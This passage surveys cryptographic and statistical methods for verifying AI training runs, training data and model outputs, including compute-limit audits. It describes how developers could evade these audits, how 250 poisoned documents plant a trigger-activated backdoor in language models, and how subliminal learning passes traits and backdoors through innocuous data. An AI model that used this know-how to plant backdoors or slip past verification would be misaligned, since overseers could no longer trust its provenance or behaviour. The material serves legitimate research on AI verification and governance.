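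*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas et al., 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that combines the proof of each new training step with the proof of the earlier steps, so that a single proof covers them all. That proof is 1.63 MB and takes 130 milliseconds to check, however long the run was. Producing it takes about 15 minutes per step for an image network with 10 million parameters and batches of 16 images. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps one after another would take almost three years.

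*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), later renamed VeriLoRA, extends proofs of training to language models with up to 13 billion parameters. It covers only fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model, and only when the fine-tuning is limited to a small adapter. Proving one step takes about 250 seconds on an A100.

Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) note that the work of proving a whole run step by step grows in proportion to the number of steps. Some systems therefore prove a narrower claim. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that a program limited the influence of each training example and added the declared amount of noise, two steps that protect the privacy of the people in the data. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves a value calculated from the finished weights. This doesn't show how the developer obtained the weights.

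The neural-network systems also replace floating-point numbers with whole numbers modulo a large prime, because their proof methods need exact arithmetic. They therefore prove a slightly different computation from the one a GPU normally performs. The replacement can also let a prover pass off a wrong result as correct by making a sum wrap around. Modulo 101, for example, 60 + 60 = 19. Melissaris and colleagues found security gaps of this kind in earlier proofs of training and inference, and closed them in their own system for decision trees by checking that every number stays within its permitted range.

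### A blueprint for frontier training

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang published *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a design for runs on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B. They start from an estimate, which they credit to Baker and colleagues, that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 5 × 10^5. For a run that costs $100 million, that would be $50 trillion. Their design avoids most of this cost by proving only random samples of the work:

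1. Before training, the developer publishes one hash that commits to the dataset, the initial weights and a specification of the training step. The specification lists every operation, its dimensions, the number formats, the order of additions and the random seed.
2. The auditor picks random documents from the committed dataset. The developer runs one training step on them and proves that it followed the specification. Without this test, the commitment would be a statement of intent with no connection to any real computation.
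3. During training, the GPUs hash six tensors in each layer at every step, including the layer's input and output. The developer publishes the Merkle roots in a chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the one before.
4. A device on the network cables hashes the messages between servers. Otherwise, the developer could invent a whole run whose commitments all agreed with each other. The device is either a tap that the auditor owns or a network card with signed firmware, which would be easier to install but less secure.
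5. The auditor challenges the developer to prove that randomly chosen parts of the run are correct. The random choices come from a seed that the auditor commits to before training and reveals only after signing the end of the chain. The developer therefore can't predict the sample, and the auditor can't change it.

Suppose the auditor picks one output of a query matrix in Llama 3.1 405B. The developer reruns that part of the step from stored weights and gives a checking program the row of 16,384 inputs, the column of 16,384 weights and the output. The program first uses Merkle paths to confirm that all of them match the published roots. It then multiplies and adds the numbers in the declared order, with the same rounding as the GPU, and compares the result with the output. If the developer's servers also sent the value over the network, the program checks whether the recorded message contains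 it.

The checking program runs inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a system that proves that a program ran correctly without revealing its inputs. The auditor receives only a proof of about 200 KB, which a laptop can check in milliseconds, and never sees the weights, the data or the specification. This keeps the model's architecture secret, but a valid proof shows only that the developer followed some procedure it had committed to. Showing that the procedure satisfies a particular rule requires an additional proof.

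Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving each multiplication and addition takes about 90 equations, so one output takes about 1.5 million. The query product for 2,048 tokens has 33.6 million outputs. Under these assumptions, checking all the matrix products in a training step of that size would take about 2 × 10^17 equations, or seven years on 1,024 GPUs. The paper gives a figure about 25 times higher, which its assumptions don't seem to support. The shortcut of comparing *A*(*Br*) with *Cr* for a random vector *r* doesn't work here, because the two calculations add numbers in different orders and round differently even when *C* is correct.

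The design therefore checks only 4,605 random outputs of each matrix product, which reduces the time to prove a full step to about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and the cost to about $14,000. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that the assumed proving speed may be optimistic and that the number of equations could be between 50 and 150.

The estimate covers only 2,048 tokens, a small part of a real training step. The paper's example run has 100,000 steps. Training Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens in that many steps would take 156 million tokens per step. Each entry in a weight correction is a sum over all the tokens in the batch, so proving even a sample of these entries for a complete step would cost much more than $14,000, unless the auditor also sampled within the batch.

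The developer must keep enough data to answer the auditor's challenges. One copy of the weights takes up 810 GB, so storing the weights from the last 100 steps takes 81 TB, which is modest for a large cluster. If the auditor can wait until the run ends and then choose any of its 100,000 steps, the developer must either store 81,000 TB or be able to reconstruct any step exactly from saved checkpoints. A missing answer counts as a failure, since a developer could otherwise hide cheating by deleting the evidence.

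### Checking a running total of FLOPs

The same design can enforce a compute limit. Before training, the developer commits to a maximum number of FLOPs. Each step proof then adds that step's FLOPs to the running total and checks that the new total does not exceed the maximum. If Llama 3.1 405B's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs were spread evenly over 100,000 steps, each step would add 3.8 × 10^20. With a declared maximum of 10^25, no valid proof would exist for step 26,316 or any later step.

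The number added at each step comes from the specification rather than from a meter on the chip, so it is a static bound on the declared work. Showing that the developer did no undeclared work takes other checks, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues analyse three ways to cheat:

- **A larger model.** If the weight matrices are wider than declared, their Merkle trees have a different shape, and the first check of a weight fails. Extra layers lead to gradients that don't match the declared network.
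- **More data.** If a developer trains on α times as much data as it committed to, a fraction 1 − 1/α of the steps use undeclared data. The probability that *q* random checks all miss this is α^(−*q*). Seven checks catch a doubling of the data with a probability of about 99%, but catching an extra 10% with the same probability takes 49.
- **More steps.** The network device counts the rounds of communication between servers, and the auditor compares this count with the declared number of steps.

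These checks would cost an estimated $15,000 to $25,000, compared with $7 million to $14 million for 500 to 1,000 full-step proofs. This makes the compute limit the most practical part of the design. But the limit applies only to the declared run, and a separate job that stays inside one server never crosses the monitored cables.

### What random checks can miss

The formula for random audits, (1 − *f*)^*k*, applies here with *k* = 4,605 checks and *f* as the fraction of false entries in a tensor:

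| False entries | Probability of missing all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 10^−20 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 99.5% |

Reducing the miss probability in the second row to 10^−20 would take about 46,000 checks and increase most of the proving computation tenfold. The design checks only 500 attention outputs, which take more work to recompute, so their protection is weaker. If 1% of attention outputs are false, the checks have about a 0.7% chance of missing all the false ones.

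A false entry doesn't become easier to find as the model uses it in later calculations. The checking program compares each output with the committed inputs, so anything the GPU computes correctly from a false number passes, no matter how wrong that number is.

These probabilities apply only if the auditor picks the affected step. Suppose a developer trains a different model elsewhere and swaps in its weights between two steps. Every later step correctly continues from the new weights, so the run contains only one false step. If the auditor checks 1,000 of 100,000 steps, it has about a 1% chance of catching the swap. This is a serious weakness for a claim about provenance, because one false step is enough to change where the final weights came from.

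Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues compare their approach to the PCP theorem, which shows that a checker can verify a long proof by reading a few random positions. But the theorem requires encoding the proof so that any error spreads over many positions. Hashing the original tensors into a Merkle tree leaves a single error in a single place, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply.

The word "proof" is therefore accurate for the sampled values, because a developer who can't break the cryptography has only a negligible chance of getting the checker to accept a false statement about them. (Balan and colleagues note that the strict term for a guarantee against cheaters with limited computing power is "argument".) For the claim that the whole run followed the procedure, the design provides only a statistical audit, in which each finding has a cryptographic proof. Balan and colleagues acknowledge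 this in an appendix, where they call the method "detection-grade".

The audit's strength also depends on a budget that the headline cost doesn't include. According to the paper, if 1% of the steps are false, checking 1,000 steps has only a 4.3 × 10^−5 probability of missing them all. Proving 1,000 steps at $14,000 each would cost $14 million, but the overall estimate allows about $326,000 for challenges, including only 10 full-step proofs. At the same 1% rate, ten steps would include a false one less than 10% of the time. The $326,000 also covers 10,000 checks of single operations and several hundred of intermediate size, which would help against cheating that affects many operations but much less against a few targeted changes.

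Proving every step, as Kaizen does, would remove the risk of missing a false one, but the claim that every step was computed correctly might be false even for an honest run. Faulty chips produce wrong results without warning about once in every 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect roughly 100 to 1,000 such errors in a run of 10 million GPU-hours. A strict checker couldn't distinguish even one of these errors from deliberate tampering, so it would reject the run unless the developer noticed each error and repeated the step. A more tolerant checker would need a limit on how many errors to accept, and a cheater could try to stay within that limit.

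### The cost of deterministic training

The developer must be able to reproduce each challenged step bit for bit, which requires training software that always adds numbers in the same order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the cost of this on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters and eight H100 chips:

| Tokens per sequence | Normal step | Deterministic step | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
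| 2,048 | 531.8 ms | 540.3 ms | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 999.1 ms | 1,038.0 ms | 3.9% |
| 8,192 | 1,129.9 ms | 1,222.0 ms | 8.2% |

Most of the slowdown comes from the backward pass of attention, which takes 23% to 82% longer in deterministic mode, and the slowdown grows with sequence length. Large runs commonly divide individual matrix products among the GPUs in a server, but the tests didn't include this. With current software, combining the partial results deterministically reduces the speed of communication between those GPUs by 64% to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect new software to avoid most of this loss, but they haven't built it.

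The whole scheme would add an estimated 2% to 10% to the cost of a run like Llama 3.1 405B. This estimate extrapolates the slowdown from a test with eight chips to a cluster of 16,384. It also assumes that hashing the tensors adds 0.5% to 1.5%, whereas the current method adds 1.6% to 3.3%. Nobody has run the complete system at any scale.

The schedule of about 36 months to a deployable proof of concept is also the paper's own estimate, and it depends on coordinated progress on 13 open problems. For example, Nvidia's communication library has no stable public format for the data it sends, so an auditor can't yet match the recorded bytes to particular tensors. The checking program also needs an exact model of how each type of chip rounds.

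### Has anyone proven backpropagation?

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think the riskiest part of their plan is proving backpropagation, the calculation of weight corrections in the backward pass. If such a proof turned out to be infeasible, they would have to redesign the protocol. They write in their appendix that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation with a million or more parameters.

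This is wrong as written, and the paper's own review of earlier work contradicts it. According to that review, zkDL covers the full training of networks with tens of millions of parameters, and VeriLoRA proves the backward pass for models with up to 13 billion. Kaizen, which the paper doesn't cite, is another counterexample.

A few paragraphs later, the appendix makes a narrower claim: nobody has proven backpropagation for a full language model in native floating-point arithmetic. The earlier systems don't contradict this. zkDL and Kaizen handle image networks, VeriLoRA updates only an adapter, and all three use whole-number arithmetic. (As its example of a proof for fine-tuning, this passage cites the paper by Garg and colleagues, which is about logistic regression.)

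The difference affects how risky the plan is. The older systems show that equations can represent a backward pass and that proofs can handle millions of parameters, but not that a proof can reproduce a GPU's rounding through an entire backward pass. The paper sets this as a goal for a transformer with at least a million parameters, and requires the gradients to match the GPU's bit for bit.

### What the blueprint leaves out

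The design covers only the initial training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. For mixture-of-experts models, the developer would also have to commit to the choice of experts at every step and prove that these were the highest-scoring ones, with a fixed rule for ties. Omitting these models leaves a large gap, because models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 use this architecture.

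The design also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own scored outputs. The training data doesn't exist when the run starts, so the developer can't commit to it in advance. Instead, the developer would commit to the random seeds and prove that each output came from the model as it stood at that point in the run. If another model assigns the scores, that model needs its own training record. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with mathematics and programming tasks, where a fixed rule can score the answers.

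The network devices can't record traffic between GPUs in the same server. When a developer divides matrix products among those GPUs, the auditor has no independent record of what they send each other and has to rely on the developer's own commitments. Nvidia's confidential computing might eventually provide a signed record, but it currently lacks the interface and the speed to do so. Runs that span several data centres raise a similar problem, since different organisations may control the links between the centres.

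## Proving which data a model was trained on

A proof of training ties a model's final weights to a committed dataset, but the commitment is only a hash and gives no information about what the documents contain. Rules about training data rest on four different claims:

- Membership: this document was in the training set.
- Exclusivity: the developer used only approved documents.
- Non-membership: the developer did not use this document.
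- Content: the training set contains nothing of a certain kind, such as instructions for making nerve agents.

Membership, exclusivity and non-membership are exact claims if "document" means a particular string of bits, and they are decidable because the dataset is finite. A content claim, which is about documents "of a certain kind", is exact only if a program determines which documents are of that kind.

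### Finding one document among a billion

A Merkle tree of depth 30 has room for 2^30 documents, or about 1.07 billion. To prove that a document *d* is in the tree, the developer provides *d*, its position and 30 hashes, *s*₁ to *s*₃₀, one for each level. The verifier then recomputes the path to the root:

1. Hash the document to get *h*₀ = *H*(*d*).
2. Write the position as 30 binary digits and look at the last one. If it is 0, the document is on the left of its pair, so *h*₁ = *H*(*h*₀ ‖ *s*₁). If it is 1, the document is on the right, so *h*₁ = *H*(*s*₁ ‖ *h*₀).
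3. Continue with the next digit and the next hash until reaching *h*₃₀.
4. Compare *h*₃₀ with the published root.

The check takes 31 hash computations. A developer could pass it with a document outside the tree only by finding two inputs with the same hash. If the document is secret, the developer can run the same check inside a zero-knowledge proof. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking a path of this depth takes about 1,500 equations, the number needed for 17 multiply-and-add steps in their training proofs.

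The path proves only that the developer committed to the document. A developer could commit to a billion documents and skip half of them during training. To show that the run used the document, the developer must also prove the training step that processed it.

### Showing that nothing else went in

Proving exclusivity has two parts. The first, showing that the dataset contains only approved documents, takes fairly little computation. A regulator publishes the Merkle root of all approved documents, and the developer proves that every hash in its dataset also appears in the regulator's tree. For a billion hashes, each with a Merkle path of 1,500 equations, the proof covers 1.5 × 10^12 equations. At the proving speed that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume, 1,024 GPUs would take about 25 minutes.

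Second, the developer must prove that no training step used data outside the committed dataset. This claim covers every step, so auditing a random sample of steps supports only a statistical version of it. The developer must also prove that the initial weights were fresh random numbers, because weights from an earlier run carry the influence of that run's data. Any later fine-tuning must be accounted for too.

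*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a public trust that would collect training data from the internet and license it to commercial developers for a share of their revenue. The proposal depends on developers using only the trust's data, so the trust would have to check that those who claim to do so aren't adding their own. Chan and colleagues would combine these checks with regulation and positive incentives.

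To prove that a document is not in the committed set, the developer can sort the hashes before building the tree. Suppose hashes were three-digit numbers and the document's hash was 500. The developer shows that position 41 holds 496 and position 42 holds 507. If the tree is sorted, 500 can't be anywhere in it. The developer also has to prove that the tree is sorted, because otherwise the document could sit out of order. A verifier who is allowed to see the hashes can check this directly, since a billion of them take up 32 GB. Proving that the developer didn't train on the document also requires proving exclusivity, meaning that training used no data outside the committed set.

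Like a list of banned models, a non-membership proof is easy to get around, because even a small change gives a file a new hash. A developer could train on a novel with one comma changed and truthfully prove that the original file was absent from the training data. A rule that also covers close copies and paraphrases needs a program to decide what counts as close, so proving compliance means proving a content claim.

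### Where the committed documents came from

Proofs of training generally assume that the committed dataset is authentic. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2026) states this assumption explicitly and excludes attacks in which the developer forges or freely chooses the dataset. If a developer fabricates documents and trains on them exactly as declared, every proof will still be valid.

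Signatures on the original files can supply some of the missing evidence. Balan and colleagues describe C2PA, an open standard under which a camera can sign each photo along with its time and place. Creators can also attach a flag showing whether they consent to AI training. But cropping or resizing the photo invalidates the camera's signature. Editing software can sign the new version, but then the verifier has to trust that software.

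Developers process data before training, for example by cleaning it and converting it into numbers. This gives the training data a different hash from the approved original, so someone has to prove that the processing was done correctly or repeat it. Balan and colleagues report that current pipelines don't make this stage fully verifiable.

### Proof-of-Training-Data

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) designed statistical tests for verifying what data a model was trained on, a problem they called Proof-of-Training-Data. They considered cryptographic proofs too slow for large models. The developer gives the verifier an unencrypted transcript containing the data, the code and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The verifier then tests whether the transcript is genuine.

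Work on proving training data has built on proof-of-learning, a method for claiming ownership of a model by presenting checkpoints from its training. The verifier reruns training between some of the checkpoints and compares the results. Researchers later showed that such schemes could accept false records. A cheater can choose initial weights that are already close to the final ones and claim they are random, or construct training examples that push the weights in the desired direction.

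Choi and colleagues close off both tricks by deriving the random seed from the dataset:

*s* = *H*(*H*(*d*₁) ‖ *H*(*d*₂) ‖ … ‖ *H*(*d*ₐ) ‖ *r*)

Here *r* is a 32-bit number that the developer chooses, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. Public random-number generators turn *s* into the initial weights and the order of the documents. If the developer changes one bit of one document, the initial weights and the entire order change. The developer can't tailor an example to push the weights in a particular direction, because it doesn't know what the weights will be when the model reads that example.

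The memorisation test checks whether the checkpoints come from the declared data, using the fact that a model predicts a text slightly better just after training on it. Choi and colleagues calculate a document's memorisation score by subtracting its loss (prediction error) from the average loss on documents held back from training. If the held-back documents have an average loss of 3.0 and the document has a loss of 2.8, its score is 0.2. In an honest run, the average score for a batch of documents jumps at the first checkpoint after the model has trained on them and then slowly declines, but an invented checkpoint doesn't produce the jump.

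The verifier can use the same scores to put an upper limit on how many declared documents the developer skipped. The verifier first finds the score that 10% of the held-back documents fall below. If the developer had skipped all the declared documents in a segment, about 10% of them would fall below that score too. If only 2% do, the developer skipped at most about a fifth of them. When the verifier samples 1% of the documents, the new tests use about 1.3% as much compute as the original training.

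### Undeclared data that the tests miss

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also tested published checkpoints from Pythia, a family of open research models, and found that the memorisation effect was clearer in larger models.

One type of forged transcript joined the beginning of one training run to the end of another. The weights jumped at the join, and later checkpoints showed no memorisation of the data used before the join. Inserting artificial checkpoints smoothed out the jump, but those checkpoints failed the memorisation test.

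Undeclared data is harder to find because the verifier can't test whether the model memorised documents the verifier doesn't have. Choi and colleagues added data to a single training segment between two checkpoints, either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% more from the code-sharing site GitHub. In both cases the weights moved unusually far during that segment, and repeating the segment on the declared data gave noticeably different weights. A developer could avoid the unusual movement by replacing some declared documents with undeclared ones, but the test for skipped documents might reveal this.

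Each segment contained about 490 million tokens, so even the 5% addition was about 25 million tokens. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests would miss a modest amount of data in a few segments. The tests therefore can't detect most copyright violations or an inserted backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. They also miss small direct edits to the weights. The seed method doesn't work for reinforcement learning. Choi and colleagues present their tests as heuristics and don't claim they are provably robust.

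### Different datasets, same weights

Proving that a dataset leads to certain weights doesn't prove that the developer used that dataset, because a different dataset can lead to the same weights. For example, a model with a single weight *w* might predict the number *w* for every input and be trained with the loss ½(*w* − *y*)², where *y* is the correct answer. The correction for each example is then proportional to *w* − *y*. This difference averages *w* − 2 both in a batch with the answers 1 and 3 and in a batch with the answers 2 and 2, so the two batches change the weight by the same amount, whatever its current value.

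A counting argument shows that large models have the same problem. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 6.5 × 10^12 bits. A dataset of 15.6 trillion tokens, at 17 bits each, takes up 2.7 × 10^14 bits, about 41 times as many. There are therefore far more possible datasets than possible sets of weights, so a fixed training program must produce identical weights from many different datasets.

To cheat, a developer would have to find such a dataset. Commitments rely on the same kind of difficulty, since hash collisions exist but are impractical to find. Choi and colleagues argue that fixing the initial weights and the order of the data makes a second dataset similarly hard to find, but they don't prove it. They also acknowledge that someone might discover data that moves the weights in a chosen direction whatever the current weights are, as in the one-weight example. They know of no method that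 does this for real networks.

This doesn't matter for a rule about the model's risks, because models with identical weights behave identically under the same settings. But a rule about copyright or consent concerns what the developer did, so the verifier needs evidence from the training run itself, such as recorded network traffic.

### Testing content with a public classifier

The 2026 blueprint by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues could support claims about a dataset, including that a public classifier flags less than a declared share of it. To check this, the auditor picks documents at random. For each one, the developer proves that it belongs to the committed dataset and that the classifier gave it a particular label.

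The Hoeffding bound converts the sample into a limit for the whole dataset. For *n* random documents, the probability that the true flagged share exceeds the share in the sample by *t* or more is at most *e*^(−2*nt*²). To get within one percentage point (*t* = 0.01) with a one-in-a-million risk of error, the auditor needs

*n* = ln(10^6) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 13.8 / 0.0002 ≈ 69,000 documents.

If a classifier flags 0.2% of a random sample of the training documents, an auditor can conclude that it would flag less than 1.2% of the full dataset. The required sample size is the same whether the dataset has a million documents or a billion.

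One percent of a billion documents is still ten million. If the classifier flags nothing in the sample, a direct calculation gives a tighter limit. When the classifier would flag a fraction *q* of the dataset, the chance that a sample of 69,000 contains none of those documents is (1 − *q*)^69,000, which falls to one in a million at *q* = 0.02%, or 200,000 documents. If the dataset contains only 250 such documents, the sample misses all of them with a probability of (1 − 2.5 × 10^−7)^69,000, or about 98.3%. An auditor who wanted a 99% chance of finding at least one would have to sample about 18 million documents.

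Running the classifier inside the proof could take a lot of computation. A network with 10 million parameters that reads 1,000 tokens performs about 10^10 multiplications per document. At 90 equations per multiplication, the proof for 69,000 documents would take 1,024 GPUs about two years. But the classifier isn't used in training, so the proof doesn't have to reproduce a GPU's rounding. A regulator could choose a classifier that uses whole numbers, so that the proof could check matrix products with a random vector, which is much faster.

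Such a proof would show how the classifier labelled the sampled documents, not whether they are harmless. Because the classifier is public, a developer can test documents in advance and reword any that it flags. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect that detecting harmful meaning hidden in the committed data would take denser sampling than enforcing a compute limit. Even checking every document wouldn't expose a harmful one that the classifier doesn't flag. The proof also wouldn't show whether a model could learn the same thing from the remaining documents.

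### Backdoors from 250 documents

The figure of 250 comes from the largest published experiment on poisoning a model's initial training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model writes normally until it sees the trigger and then produces gibberish.

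The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens and roughly a sixtieth of the smallest addition that Choi and colleagues detected.

Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in two smaller sets of experiments. In one, they continued training a Pythia model so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. The attack's success again depended more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

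Backdoors more complex than producing gibberish may need more examples. Further training on clean data weakened the language-switching backdoor, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors from initial training survive the safety training that developers normally do afterwards. Applying the figure of 250 to a billion documents is also an extrapolation, because a billion documents of the same average length would be about six times as much data as their largest model was trained on.

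A filter for random text would probably catch these documents if the developer ran it on the whole dataset. Other attacks leave less evidence in the training data, such as a method cited by Souly and colleagues that teaches a model how to respond to a specific prompt without ever including the response in the data.

The attacker could also be someone other than the developer. According to another estimate that Souly and colleagues cite, an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. If an honest developer collected the altered pages, committed to them and produced a valid proof of every training step, the model could still have a backdoor.

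### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, creates a problem even for a classifier that checks every document. *Mechanist* (2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, through fine-tuning or a system prompt, and have it answer unrelated prompts. They discard any answers that might hint at the trait and fine-tune a "student" on the rest. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher but without the trait.

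In an example from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a teacher model prompted to be obsessed with cats continues sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". After training on these numbers, the student sometimes shows the same enthusiasm for cats when asked about its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also in a smaller Qwen model. According to earlier work cited in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), backdoors can also pass from teacher to student this way.

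A classifier that looks for text about cats finds nothing to flag in a list of numbers. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) points out that even someone who traced the behaviour back to the right data would not see the connection. It also warns that the effect could occur by accident or be used for poisoning.

The effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, though *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites newer work that found transfer between different models when the teacher's prompts covered many subjects. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes how the student may pick up a related trait instead of the teacher's. As its title indicates, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small adapter. The standard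 experiment fine-tunes a finished model on the output of a single teacher, so it provides little evidence about what a small amount of such data would do in a full training run.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that the transferred trait corresponds to a particular direction in the model's activations. Training a student on data from a teacher whose activations were shifted in that direction made the student name cats about 20 times as often as the original model did, and removing the direction from the training data prevented the transfer. Earlier work found that the transfer depends mostly on a few tokens that teachers with different traits would have chosen differently. Finding those tokens requires comparing the teachers, which an auditor with only the dataset cannot do.

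Some newer methods look for suspicious subsets of a dataset instead of judging each document separately. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reviews several of them, as well as a defence that keeps a trait from appearing in the model's answers but doesn't stop the model from learning it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* identifies the trait from the change in the student model's weights, without access to the data.

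For data that other models wrote, a rule about where the data came from may work better than a rule about what it contains. A developer could commit to a record of which model generated each document, and an auditor could then check whether that model and the new one share a base model. Such a rule would matter more if synthetic text replaces human writing in training data, a possibility that Chan and colleagues raised in 2023. But the auditor would also need evidence of the generating model's traits, which a record of that model's own training data would not be enough to establish.

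## Proving a model's outputs on a fixed set of inputs

A record of training data doesn't establish what a model does, so an auditor also has to test the model. The simplest behavioural claim covers a fixed list of inputs, for example that a model answers each of 1,000 exam questions correctly. To make this claim exact, the parties have to agree on the questions, the decoding settings and a grader, which is a program that marks each answer as a pass or a failure. The claim is then decidable, because an auditor can run the model on every question, with a limit on answer length so that each run ends, and apply the grader.

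An auditor who has a model's weights can check its outputs on a fixed set of inputs without the developer's help. If the developer keeps the weights secret, the auditor must either trust the developer's published scores or test the model through its online service, without knowing whether customers get the same model. A third option is a zero-knowledge proof that the scores came from the weights the developer committed to, which doesn't reveal the weights.

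### One proof for each output

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto et al., 2024) proposed publishing test results together with such proofs. The developer publishes a hash of the weights and proves, for each test input, that a model with this hash gives the stated output. Anyone can then calculate the score and check that all the proofs refer to the same hash. The developer can also hide the outputs and prove only the score, but a single accuracy figure for a face-recognition model could conceal that the model works much better on white and male faces.

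The hash also lets a customer who doubts a later answer challenge the developer to prove that it came from the tested weights. The developer can deliver answers immediately and produce the proofs afterward.

In 2024, proving outputs was far too slow for useful language models. South and colleagues needed 2,781 seconds to prove a single token of output from a transformer with 250,000 parameters. At that rate, proving a 100-token answer one token at a time would have taken 77 hours.

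Another 2024 system, zkLLM, handled language models with up to 13 billion parameters, which *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* calls a milestone. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed it on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. Producing a proof took 388 seconds and checking it took 2.36 seconds. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, presents a similar system for smaller models.

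### Checking long sums and looking up functions

Proofs for language models rely heavily on sumcheck, a protocol from the early 1990s that lets a verifier check the total of a long list without adding it up. Suppose the list is 3, 5, 2, 7 and the prover claims a total of 17. The prover writes the list as a formula with two variables, *T*(*x*, *y*) = 3 + 2*x* − *y* + 3*xy*, which gives the four numbers when *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. It then commits to this formula in a way that lets it later prove the value of *T* at any point.

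1. The prover adds *T*(*x*, 0) and *T*(*x*, 1) and sends the result, 5 + 7*x*. The verifier checks that the values at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 add up to 17. It then picks a random *x*, say 4, where the formula gives 33.
2. The prover sends *T*(4, *y*) = 11 + 11*y*. The verifier checks that the values at *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 add up to 33 and picks a random *y*, say 10, where the formula gives 121.
3. The prover opens the commitment at (4, 10). The value there must be 121.

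To claim a total of 18, the prover would have to send a false formula in step 1, such as 6 + 6*x*, which matches the true formula only at *x* = 1. For any other *x*, the prover has to defend another false value in step 2, and the final check against the commitment will almost certainly fail. Real systems pick the random numbers from an enormous range, so a match is extremely unlikely. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of terms, and a sum of 16,384 terms takes only 14 rounds.

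Functions such as exponentials don't reduce to short sums and products. For these, the prover uses a public table of inputs and outputs and proves that every pair it used is in the table. It combines each pair into a single number. For a random β, the sum of 1/(β + *s*) over the pairs *s* it used must equal the sum of *m*/(β + *t*) over the table entries *t*, where *m* is how often it used *t*. A pair from outside the table adds a fraction to the first sum that has no match in the second.

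### Committing to the weights before seeing the test

*zkLLMPoT*, a paper from October 2026, uses both techniques in a test that the developer can't prepare for:

1. The auditor decides what to measure and which results count as a pass. The default measure is the model's loss on the test text. The developer turns the measure and the model's architecture into a public set of equations.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
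3. The auditor reveals the test sequences.
4. The developer runs the model on them and commits to the result and to the intermediate values of each layer.
5. The developer proves the result by working backwards through the model. Sumcheck turns a claim about a layer's output into a claim about its weights and a claim about its input, which is the output of the layer before.
6. The auditor compares the last remaining claim about the input with the test sequences, checks the claims about weights against the commitment from step 2, and accepts if the result is in the agreed range.

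If the developer saw the test sequences before committing to the weights, it could train the model to do well on exactly those sequences. The proof would be valid, but the result would be weak evidence of how the model does on other text. After committing, the developer can't change the weights without breaking the commitment. Committing first doesn't help if the auditor uses a public benchmark, because the developer may have trained on it long before. The auditor also needs new sequences for the developer's next model.

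*zkLLMPoT* reports that generating a proof for 512 tokens on an A100 takes 41 to 59 seconds for four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Checking the proof takes less than half a second. Committing to the weights takes another 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models and about half an hour for the largest, but the developer does this only once per model.

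These times are totals for selected operators. The researchers timed each type of operation separately, using synthetic numbers with the right dimensions, then multiplied each time by how often the model performs that operation and added up the results. They interpolated some of the times for non-linear functions. They say the prototype can combine the pieces into a full proof, but they report no complete run on a real model, so the real time could be longer.

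### Complete proofs for larger models

Two systems published in November 2026 produce complete proofs. Anthropic tested one of them, FlashProve, on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active per token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second on one H100 and hides the weights. Proving takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference. A proof for 1,024 tokens takes about 17 seconds to check.

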